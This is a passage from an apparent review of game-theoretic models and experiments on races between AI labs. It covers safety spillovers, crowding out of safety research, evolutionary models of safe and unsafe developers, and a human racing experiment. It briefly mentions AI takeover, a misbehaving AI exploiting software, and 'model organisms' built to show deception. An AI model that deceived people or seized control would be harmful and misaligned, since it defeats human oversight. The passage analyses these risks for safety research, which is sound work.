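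The results depend heavily on the strength of the contest. If a head start counts for half as much, three labs cut their research to 8 percent and the chance of disaster falls to 49 percent. If it counts for twice as much, they raise their research to the 95 percent limit and the chance rises to 81 percent. Reducing the prize from half to a quarter of what the labs stand to earn has about the same effect as halving the value of a head start.

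Gan also repeats the calibration with a 25 percent chance of disaster at full speed, still above the median of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. The common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8 percent. A racing lab accepts a month's delay when V reaches 1.7 percent, about seven times the common rule's threshold, compared with 33 times in the earlier calibration. Making the prize independent of speed closes 69 percent of the gap if that change is made first and 20 percent if it is made second, an average of 44 percent. So at this lower risk, more of the gap comes from labs counting only their own share of the danger than from the contest for the prize.

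One lab's restraint looks somewhat more effective in this case. If one of three labs slows to the common-rule share and the others stay at 50 percent, the chance of disaster falls from 25 to about 18.5 percent. Even before the rivals respond, this closes about 30 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent when the starting risk is 75 percent.

Gan's explanation of the 50 percent share fails if the starting risk is below about 12 percent, because the danger is then so small that labs would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed won them nothing. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because each month of exposure is then more dangerous and waiting is worth less. If κ stays at its baseline value instead, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff period put 95 percent of their computing power into research, which is the limit.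 In a 36-month period they put in 33 percent and face a 66 percent chance of disaster.

In all of these checks, each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout the takeoff period, so it can't respond to its rivals along the way, the way the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can. The 27 percent figure therefore measures what restraint achieves when rivals adapt to it as a given rather than treat it as an offer of mutual restraint that they might accept.

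## Safety research that spreads from a cautious lab to its rivals

In the simulation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding a third lab to a race between two raised the risk of disaster, however cautious the third lab was. But the simulated labs couldn't use each other's safety research, whereas real labs can. If rivals adopt a cautious entrant's safety discoveries, this safety spillover might outweigh the pressure the entrant adds to the race.

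The benefit of safety research spreading to rivals depends on the kind of research. A new method, such as an automated test that replaces weeks of manual checks, can let a lab reach the same level of safety with less work. Other research protects everyone regardless of what a rival does, for example by fixing weaknesses in widely used software before a misbehaving AI can exploit them. Published safety research can also help rivals build more capable AI.

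Small changes to Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model can represent this, though they did not consider any of it. The worked cases in the next two subsections are new calculations that use the model's public-information rules, under which a leader ahead by Δ can adopt a safety level of Δ/e.

### Making safety cheaper

Suppose a cautious entrant publishes a method that reduces the penalty for full precautions from one point to k points for every team, so a team's score becomes c − ks. Dividing every score by k gives c/k − s and doesn't change who wins. This is the original model with every capability divided by k, so µ becomes µ/k and the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(ke).

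With e = 1 and µ = 0.6, two teams face a risk of 1 − 0.6/3, or 80 percent. A third team raises it to 1 − 0.6/4, or 85 percent. If the third team's research cuts the cost of safety, k, by a quarter to 0.75, then µ/k is 0.8 and the risk falls back to 1 − 0.8/4, or 80 percent, so the research exactly offsets the risk added by the team's entry.

In general, a team that joins n others has to reduce k, the cost of safety, to (n + 1)/(n + 2) to make up for its arrival, provided µ/k stays below e. A sixth team, for example, has to cut the cost by only a seventh. A second team can't make up for its arrival this way, because a lone team already takes full precautions.

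These figures are averages over all the capabilities the teams might draw, and a particular race may need a bigger reduction in the burden of safety precautions. In the earlier example with incumbents at 0.6 and 0.4, an ordinary entrant at 0.5 halves the leader's gap, so that burden would also have to halve. An entrant that never cuts its precautions and stays behind the leader adds no pressure, so if the leader adopts its method, the whole reduction is a net gain.

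The risk also depends on which teams use the method. The next table shows results for a gap of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a method that reduces what a team gives up for safety by a quarter.

| Who uses the cheaper method | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 60% |
| Only the second team | 0.32 | 68% |
| Both teams | 0.53 | 47% |
| Only the leader | 0.80 | 20% |

If only the second-place team has the safety method, it can overtake the leader while giving up fewer of its own precautions. Overtaking becomes more tempting, so the leader has to cut its safety further. A second-place lab can therefore raise the risk by keeping a good safety method to itself, whereas publishing the method lowers it. At an enmity of 1, the method changes the risk only if the leader adopts it.

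The leader may not want to adopt a cautious lab's safety research. A forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research. Cautious labs have the same incentives, but their leaders' values make them more likely to act on the research, even if that means refusing profitable contracts. This objection is weaker for methods that save money or time, which a lab can adopt for selfish reasons, than for research that mainly concludes a lab should slow down.

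### Protection that works whatever a rival does

Suppose instead that the cautious lab gives every lab protection b, whatever precautions that lab takes. An AI built with no precautions then succeeds with probability b, and an AI built with safety level s succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)s. Surprisingly, a small amount of this protection can make disaster more likely.

If the leader's AI would succeed with probability P, the second team gets (1 − e)P by losing. To win, it has to take Δ less care than the leader. Because of the protection, this lowers the chance of success by only (1 − b)Δ, so winning is worth almost P − (1 − b)Δ. The second team accepts defeat only if P is no higher than

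(1 − b)Δ/e.

Shared safety research makes it safer to cut corners, which makes overtaking the leader more tempting. The leader responds by lowering its own safety level by b/(1 − b), which more than cancels the protection the research provides.

But nothing can force the leader's safety level below Δ, because at Δ the leader can't lose even to a rival that takes no precautions. Once the leader is at this floor, any further protection is a pure gain. The figures below use a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5.

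| Free protection b | Leader's safety level | Leader's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the second team gets half of 0.36, or 0.18, if it loses. If it wins, its AI has a safety level of about 0.09 and succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.18. The team therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would have one if the leader took any more care.

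Economists call this offsetting behaviour. The best-known example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers take more risks when their cars have mandatory safety equipment. In the 2013 model, precautions that slow a team less don't cause the same problem, because the team then gains less speed by skipping them. Protection that comes from another lab's research leaves that gain unchanged and makes skipping precautions less dangerous.

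The backfire is small when averaged over all the capabilities teams might have. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.4, a third team raises the risk from 73 to 80 percent. A gift of 2 or 3 percent protection then adds only 0.3 percentage points, because in close races the leader soon reaches its floor. The gift lowers the risk once the protection, b, is above about 6 percent, and it offsets the third team's added risk at about 18 percent. With e = 1, the leader is at the floor from the start, so every gift lowers the risk. If µ is 0.6 in that case, protection of about 6 percent is enough to bring the risk back from 85 to 80 percent.

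### Whether labs speed up as safety improves

Gan's simulation shows a similar response in a race that unfolds over time. Gan makes safety research more productive at every lab, which has much the same effect as a steady supply of useful findings from outside. The second column shows what would happen if the three labs kept half their computing power on capability research. The last two columns show what the labs actually do.

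| Productivity of safety research | Risk at a 50% research share | Research share labs choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The labs lose 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain by racing faster. They might lose more in the last row if they had not reached the limit on how much computing power they can put into research.

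The table also gives a rough break-even point for a cautious entrant. When each lab carries a fixed hazard of its own, going from two racing labs to three raises the risk from 56 to 75 percent. To bring the risk back to 56 percent, the third lab would have to make everyone's safety research more than one and a half times as productive.

In Gan's model, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. If all three labs pooled their safety research without any duplication, each would have three times as much research to draw on but would learn only about 1.37 times as fast. The risk would be roughly 63 percent, still higher than with two labs that share nothing. A breakthrough could do better, because the square root describes the return on more of the same work.

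Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result in their two-firm model, where faster safety progress favours pacing. Suppose the safety threshold rises at speed g, the hazard is constant above that threshold, and the profit parameters are those of the earlier example. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.4, and lowers the hazard at which permanent racing stops being an equilibrium from 1 to 0.8. At a hazard of 0.9, where firms could have ended up either racing or pacing, the higher g means permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

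Faster safety progress in this model makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly. It also makes restraint less of a sacrifice, because a firm that keeps to the threshold can grow faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first. In Gan's model, labs get no such benefit from keeping pace with safety, and better safety research mainly changes how much danger another month of waiting would remove.

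But even very fast safety progress may not end the race. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, permanent racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to full speed. Under their formulas, with the earlier parameters and a discount rate of 3, racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.5 unless the hazard grows by more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. At g = 0.9, that limit is about 4.75, and it never falls below 4. A firm that expects its rival to race can therefore still prefer to race, although both would be better off pacing.

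Neither model lets a lab choose how much safety research to do, so neither can show whether rivals would do less because a cautious lab did more.

### When one lab gives more, others may give less

Published safety research is close to a public good, because labs can use it without paying and one lab's use leaves just as much for the others. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian studied voluntary contributions to such goods in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). When one contributor gives more, the others usually give less because they already benefit from the extra contribution, an effect known as crowding out.

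In a simple example, two labs each have 10 units of money to divide between their own business and safety research that protects both. Each lab's payoff is the money it keeps multiplied by the total both labs spend on safety research. If the other lab spends g on safety research, a lab maximizes its payoff by spending 5 − g/2. When both labs do this, each spends 3.33, for a total of 6.67.

When a cautious lab enters and commits to contributing 6, the two incumbents cut their contributions from 3.33 to 1.33 each, so total safety research rises only from 6.67 to 8.67. Two-thirds of the entrant's contribution replaces research that the incumbents would otherwise have funded.

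The effect also depends on where the entrant's money comes from. If one of the two original labs splits into two ordinary labs with 5 units each, the total falls from 6.67 to 5. Neither half contributes anything, because each has less money to spare and still benefits from the other original lab's research. A cautious spin-off would have to contribute more than an ordinary lab of its size to restore the old total.

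Crowding out happens only if rivals would otherwise have paid for the same kind of work. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore argues that safety work resembling what companies already do barely changes how much safety they supply. It also suggests that preventing visible problems might remove warning signs that would have prompted more caution or stricter liability laws. That mechanism stops working once AI systems can take over, because inadequate safety might then lead to a takeover without a prior warning sign.

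Competition can also discourage firms from doing research that spreads. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), each of two firms does research that lowers its own production costs, and a fraction of the saving goes to its rival. This spillover helps the rival, but the research also hurts it by making the first firm a stronger competitor. The help outweighs the harm if the fraction is above one half. A firm acting alone ignores this net benefit to its rival, so firms do more research when they plan it jointly. Below one half, joint planning leads to less research.

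Published safety methods probably have a spillover well above one half, which suggests that labs should fund some of this work together. But d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1988 model deals with ordinary production costs. Unlike the firms in that model, a lab has a reason to give safety knowledge away, because it gains when its rival's AI is less likely to cause a disaster.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* applies this economics to AI. It argues that companies have good reason to make small improvements to established methods but probably do too little exploratory research, such as work on AI designs with formal safety guarantees. Exploratory research is expensive up front, and competitors can easily use the results. One remedy would be to require AI companies to buy insurance from an insurer they own together, which could fund research for all of them. Car insurers already pay for a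 joint institute that studies crashes and safer designs. But an insurer would be unlikely to fund entirely new approaches that had no bearing on its customers' existing products.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working with its two top competitors on AI safety. The three companies want to launch a safety standards body by the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Shared standards could help safety methods spread, but they wouldn't necessarily bring funding for new research.

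### The research companies have reason to do and share

A cautious lab can add most by working on problems that its rivals neglect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for such gaps by sorting 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 percent were on training AI with human feedback, 24 percent on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 13 percent on making systems behave reliably in unusual situations, and 11 percent on testing for dangerous properties.

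They then asked whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does well on all three because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to cause offence, so a rival would pay for most of that work even if the cautious lab did not.

Three areas had few or no papers, and commercial incentives to study them were unlikely to grow. They were risks from interactions between AI systems, new designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show a fault such as deception. Companies may avoid building model organisms because the work could alarm the public, encourage regulation or be used against them in court as evidence that they knew of a danger. A lab willing to ignore commercial incentives would displace little work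 by others in these areas.

Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic had published most of the interpretability papers they counted, and they suggest that its values and history may explain this better than ordinary commercial incentives. This is some evidence that a safety-minded company can change what research gets done. But the count is more than two years old, leaves out unpublished work, and doesn't show how useful the papers were or whether rivals adopted the results.

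*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also finds that corporate research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and neglects their effects on users and society. Outside researchers can't easily fill this gap without data on how people use the products. A cautious lab could share that data.

Labs also have reasons to keep safety work private. Details of a defence can help attackers get around it, and a method that improves the product may be more valuable if kept secret. Sometimes nobody at the lab wants to take the time to write a paper. A cautious lab's most effective research may therefore be the least likely to spread, unless the lab shares it privately with its rivals.

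A promise to do safety research can be as hard to keep as a promise to slow down. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. OpenAI later disbanded the team responsible, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* describes as the company's only one dedicated to controlling future superhuman systems.

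Racing can reduce the amount of safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time to study AI systems at each level of capability, and that fierce competition draws people away from safety work. Many methods for evaluating risk also work only within a certain range of capabilities, so a cautious lab that speeds up frontier development may make its own published methods obsolete sooner.

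### Capability findings that leak out with the safety work

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so there is no clear boundary between safety research and capability research. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique but which also made chatbots much more useful. Interpretability can help engineers understand and improve their models. Tests of whether an AI can act autonomously give developers a target to aim for, and the people who run the tests often have to find ways to draw out more of the model's abilities.

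In the 2013 model, a leak does no harm if it raises every team's capability by the same amount, because the gaps stay the same. It does harm if it helps followers catch up. Suppose a publication cuts the cost of safety to k but also narrows the leader's gap by a fraction l. The leader can then afford a safety level of

(1 − l)Δ/(ke).

If a safety paper makes safety a quarter cheaper and narrows the gap between labs by a quarter, the two effects on risk cancel. If it narrows the gap by more than that, the world would have been safer without it. Nobody has measured either fraction for a real publication, so we can't use the formula to determine whether any particular safety technique did net harm.

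Unlike the 2013 model, Gan's includes dates. Suppose a leak makes every lab's capability research 10 percent faster at any given research share. If the labs keep that share at 50 percent, they finish the takeoff period about a month earlier and the risk rises from 75 to about 77 percent. But if fear of disaster is the only thing holding them back, as Gan assumes, they cut their research share to about 41 percent and finish on the original date, and the risk doesn't change. The first response seems more realistic, because labs have commercial reasons to keep using the computing power they have set aside for research.

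In another of Gan's models, a regulator must decide how one lab divides its computing power before learning how safety research works. In one version, not knowing whether safety research also advances capability can raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice. If safety research doesn't advance capability, uncertainty about how well it works raises that chance by less than 0.3 points.

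Leakage has quite a different effect in Gan's case where every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, so that all labs work from a single shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. Each lab also has to consider the danger its research creates across the industry. If one of N labs does more research, the shared frontier advances by one Nth as much as if they all did. This reduces the added hazard and the benefit of earlier arrival by the same factor, so N cancels out. A lab then accepts another month's delay whenever that delay is worthwhile for the industry as a whole. In the baseline, the labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule, and the risk falls from 75 to 6 percent.

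This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which the leader takes no precautions when the gap is zero, but the two cases differ in whether a lab can get ahead. In the 2013 model, either of two level teams can win by taking slightly less care than the other. In Gan's case, no lab can get ahead because its rivals immediately gain any progress it makes.

Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this. Any delay gives the publishing lab a head start, private research gives labs a reason to race again, and foreign rivals can read the findings as well. A cautious lab also can't bring about the result alone. If it publishes its capability findings while its rivals keep theirs secret, the rivals can build on its work and get ahead, so labs still have a reason to race.

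## Simulated populations of safe and unsafe developers

Most of the models so far assume that competitors work out their best reply to one another. Evolutionary game theory makes the much weaker assumption that players in a large population follow simple strategies and copy those that have done well. The model then tracks which strategies spread. Biologists first used the theory to study animals, but the "evolution" can also be a change in beliefs and norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains. In these models, a cautious developer can also affect its rivals by being copied.

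### A race in which developers copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race of W development rounds between two developers. In each round, a developer is either safe, which costs c, or unsafe, which costs nothing and makes it s times as fast. An unsafe developer therefore finishes in W/s rounds. The two share a market income of b per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie.

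In each round, a developer that acts unsafely is found out with probability p_fo, in which case it earns no income for that round. A developer that is unsafe throughout also has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

Developers follow one of three strategies:

- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which means being safe in the first round and then copying whatever the rival did in the previous round.

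From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff per round, f₁, with that of another developer, f₂. It adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(f₂ − f₁))),

where β measures how much payoffs matter. At β = 0.1, a developer copies another that earns 10 more in 73 percent of comparisons. Occasionally a developer also tries a strategy at random.

The next table applies these rules to a race of 100 rounds with a prize of 10,000, or 100 per round. The disaster risk is 50 percent, and the other values (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5) are ones Han and colleagues use. Each figure is the average payoff per round for the developer named on the left.

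| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 2 |
| Always unsafe | 76 | 38 |

These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe conduct spreads. If the disaster risk rises to 90 percent, the payoffs in the bottom row fall to 15 and 8, and the race becomes a coordination game.

Safety can then take over, but a lone safe developer can't easily start the process. Among unsafe rivals it earns 2 while they earn 8, so it is more likely to copy them than they are to copy it. Safety has to spread by chance until safe developers make up about 14 percent of the population, when they begin to earn more on average than unsafe ones.

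### When unsafe conduct spreads

To find out which of two strategies is likely to prevail, Han and colleagues compare the strategies' payoffs in a population split equally between them. If the population is large, the strategy with the higher payoff is more likely to replace the other than to be replaced by it.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. It also gets there s times as fast, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. Safety therefore prevails if

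B/2 > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, safe conduct spreads only if the disaster risk, p_r, exceeds 78 percent. But developers would all be better off safe than unsafe whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent. Between these two values, unsafe conduct spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. Conditional safety doesn't help, because a developer that reacts after one round never catches up.

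In a long race, the prize is so far off that income along the way matters more. A conditionally safe developer then does well, because after the first round an unsafe rival no longer gets a larger share of the market. The table shows the disaster risk above which each statement holds at s = 1.5. The long-race figures come from putting b = 4 and c = 1 into the paper's formulas.

| Race | Developers earn more if all are safe | Always safe beats always unsafe | Conditionally safe beats always unsafe |
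|---|---|---|---|
| Short, two developers | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| Short, five developers | 33% | 94% | 94% |
| Long, unsafe conduct never comes to light | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| Long, it comes to light half the time | 33% | Any risk | 17% |

In a long race, the risk of being caught strongly deters developers from being unsafe. If a developer who is caught also loses income for many later rounds, the deterrent is as strong as if detection were certain. In a short race, even this longer penalty has no effect, because the lost income is trivial compared with the prize.

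### Whether unsafe conduct can be better for society

Han and colleagues conclude that, below the thresholds in the second column, unsafe conduct is better for society and safety rules would do harm. In the long race without detection, conditional safety spreads when the disaster risk is between 25 and 50 percent, although developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that range.

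"Society" in this model consists only of the developers, and its welfare is their average payoff. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that wipe out a safe rival's earnings, but in a short race this makes no difference because the safe rival would have lost the prize anyway. They assume that two unsafe developers face the same disaster risk as one. If either could independently cause a disaster that ruined both, the short-race threshold would fall from 33 to 18 percent, and counting harm to the public would lower it further. The argument for tolerating unsafe conduct may apply to a product that fails and ruins its maker, but not to the disasters in most of the other race models.

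The long-race result also depends on the payoff formulas assigning no disaster risk to a conditionally safe developer that turns unsafe to match its rival. If that developer bore the same risk as the rival, it would prevail only above 50 percent, and there would no longer be a range in which safety spreads while lowering developers' payoffs.

### Adding teams

With N developers in a short race, the risk above which safety prevails is

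1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

The risk of disaster above which imitation leads developers to choose safety rises from 78 percent with two developers to 88 percent with three and 94 percent with five. A single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The risk above which everyone would be better off safe stays at 33 percent, so adding competitors widens the range of risks in which imitation leads developers to be unsafe even though all would be better off safe.

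These thresholds apply to groups drawn from a mixed population. The same payoffs also apply when an always-safe developer joins others that are already safe. Each of N safe developers expects B/N, while one that turns unsafe expects (1 − p_r)sB, so mutual safety is stable only if p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(Ns). This threshold is 67 percent for two developers and 78 percent for three. At a risk of 70 percent, adding a third safe developer therefore gives the incumbents a reason to turn unsafe, as in the three-lab example at the start. If the incumbents are already unsafe, the newcomer never wins the prize and affects them only if they copy it.

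In long races, by contrast, conditional safety still prevails above 25 percent however many developers there are, because one developer's unsafe conduct provokes all the others. But the market doesn't grow with the number of developers, so with b = 4 and c = 1, four safe developers would spend their entire income on safety.

### Cutting one corner

An always-safe developer is also vulnerable to a rival that is unsafe only once. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival, to interpret an online experiment with a race that lasts nine rounds on average.

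Against an always-safe rival, the new strategy is unsafe only in the first round, where it gains half a step. It then matches the rival and wins the whole prize. Its risk is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which it was unsafe, so with a maximum risk of 90 percent and a nine-round race, it faces a risk of only 10 percent. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels studied.

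When payoffs strongly influence copying, the always-unsafe strategy is most common if the maximum risk is below about 20 percent. Between 20 and 60 percent, the strategy that starts unsafe and then copies is most common, and most conduct is still unsafe. Above 60 percent, conditional safety becomes the most common strategy, and unsafe conduct almost disappears.

Conditional safety succeeds partly because only a winner can suffer the setback. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind and stays there, so it avoids the setback. Being behind would not protect it from a disaster that hurt everyone.

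An entrant that stays safe whatever its rivals do therefore gives them little reason to be safe. An entrant that starts safe and then matches its rivals' behavior has more influence, but it has to be willing to become unsafe.

### A few safe developers with many connections

In the models above, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network. Each developer races only against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs from all these races and copies only its neighbours. The model leaves out conditional safety.

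On a square grid where every developer has four neighbours, the results barely change. They change much more in networks of 1,000 developers that also average about four links each but have a few hubs with many more. In short races on these networks, unsafe conduct becomes less common in the range where it leaves everyone worse off, especially if a developer's neighbours tend to be linked to each other. The improvement is partial, and Cimpeanu and colleagues still see a need for regulation in that range.

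The payoffs in the first table suggest that hubs matter because being copied hurts an unsafe hub and helps a safe one. An unsafe hub with 50 safe neighbours earns about 3,800 per round, but this falls to about 1,900 once its neighbours copy it. A safe hub earns about 2,550 once its neighbours copy it, and its earnings stay at that level.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers permanently safe, whatever they earn, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In a short race with a 50 percent disaster risk, converting the hubs sharply reduces unsafe conduct among the remaining developers. Converting developers with fewer links adds less, and the benefit soon levels off. Converting the less connected developers first produces no comparable drop in unsafe conduct. When the researchers make only a tenth of the hubs permanently safe, giving those hubs extra money or speed helps only slightly.

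In a long race, placing one permanently safe developer at the largest hub usually makes the whole population of 1,000 developers safe. This happens both at a disaster risk of 30 percent, where developers earn more if all are safe, and at 10 percent, where they earn less if all are safe.

This simulation is the closest these models come to a cautious and influential entrant, but it converts an existing hub and adds no competitor. The method that generates these networks gives a newcomer only two links at first. The result therefore applies to a safety-minded lab that is already influential, or to an incumbent that becomes safety-minded. In Gan's simulation, too, a cautious lab lowered the risk when it replaced an ordinary lab but raised it when it joined as an additional competitor.

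The few leading AI labs all compete with and watch one another, so they are closer to a simulated population in which every developer is connected to every other. In that population, making 10 percent of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the others.

The advantage of hubs also depends on adding up payoffs across links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's total by its number of links, the network makes almost no difference. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* reports a similar weakness in simpler games, where uneven networks help cooperation only if taking part takes little from a player's payoff. *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) found that people playing on such networks responded to what their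 neighbours did and ignored what those neighbours earned.

### What imitation leaves out

Evolutionary models can show which habits would survive if many developers copied whatever seemed to work. That may reasonably describe how testing practices or release schedules spread among hundreds of AI companies. It fits a race between a handful of frontier labs less well, because they plan ahead, anticipate each other's moves and know that their own choices affect the outcome. With only three or four labs, the history and leadership of each can matter more than the average success of a strategy.

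Copying also works only if past payoffs are a good guide to future ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In Han and colleagues' model, the payoffs that developers compare include the average losses from disasters, whereas real developers see only what has happened so far. Before the first disaster, unsafe conduct looks profitable however dangerous it is, so imitation would spread it even at risk levels where the model predicts safe conduct. Developers would have no chance to learn from a first disaster severe enough to be the last.

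A strategy that nobody follows can't spread by imitation. A cautious entrant could therefore help just by showing that a safe way of working exists and can succeed, though the models assume that developers would occasionally experiment with it anyway.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that models of this kind mostly assume a winner-takes-all race and neglect users, whose trust could speed up or slow down development. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the race might lengthen if unsafe conduct is discovered, but their model keeps its length, W, fixed. If discovery did lengthen the race, a careful developer would give up less of its chance at the prize.

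## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models assume when moving faster is risky and a rival is close. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose four-strategy model appeared in the previous section, had people play such a race online.

### A race between strangers

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants were 28 on average, and 44 percent came from South Africa. Each played a company racing against one randomly chosen stranger. The session took about 20 minutes and paid £2 plus a bonus.

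In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players also earn a small income of 1 unit each if both choose Safe, or 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

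The winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that chose Unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser faces no such risk, and one player's setback never hurts the other.

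From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the two higher levels and found no difference between them. Before the race, each participant also chose among six gambles, but this measure of attitude to risk didn't predict who would choose Unsafe.

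The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Given the overall Unsafe rate of 58 percent, this means roughly 67 percent after an Unsafe move and 47 percent after a Safe one. Since the players were strangers matched at random, they probably influenced each other, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2.3 figure comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. In their planned model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds ratio is only 1.3 to 1.8, depending on the player's own last move, which is the strongest predictor.

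### Does falling behind make players reckless?

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that players who were behind took more risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent.

This result is fragile, because it only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048) and loses it if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with slightly more Unsafe choices by those who were ahead. An analysis that pools these situations also gives weak evidence in that direction. One reason may be that choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so reckless players are more likely to be leading. Researchers would have to assign head starts at random to separate the effect of being behind from the habits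 of the people who fall behind.

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model with public information, the risk comes from the leader, and both teams take more care as the gap widens, as long as enmity is below 1. Leaders in the experiment also took more care as the gap widened, at least after two Safe moves. Followers took less care as they fell further behind, which is closer to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where the laggard gambles.

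The experiment doesn't test whether closeness itself reduces safety. Its analysis fits a straight line across positions from far behind to far ahead, which can't show whether both players take the most risks when they are nearly level.

The payoffs also give a player who is behind an unusual reason to be reckless. Unsafe earns 1.4 units more per round than Safe whatever the rival does, and only a winner can have a setback. A player who expects to lose can therefore take the extra income at no risk. A lab that feared causing a disaster would not have that reason, even if it expected to lose.

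In experiments based on patent races, where moving faster costs money, players who are behind tend to invest less. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 participants play 470 two-player races to 16 points. In each round, a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points, and both gained an extra point if both invested. Some races started level, while in others one player started two or four points ahead. In the longer races, players invested an average of 1.65 points a round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. Those who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

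Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, in which stronger competition led firms that were level to invest more and laggards to invest less. Zizzo's 2002 test of the Harris and Vickers model, mentioned in the first section, gives less support to this pattern. Competitors who were level invested more near the end of the race, but those who were behind didn't stop investing as the gap widened.

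Most of this evidence supports the theory that competitors race harder when they are close together. But it measures spending on research, and skipping precautions saves money, so a lab that has fallen behind might spend less on research and still become less careful.

A close race may also make cooperation easier at first. In an experiment by Silipo (2005), as summarized by Kassab and Xie, players could choose to do their research together. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started at different positions, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

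### More rivals, more risk

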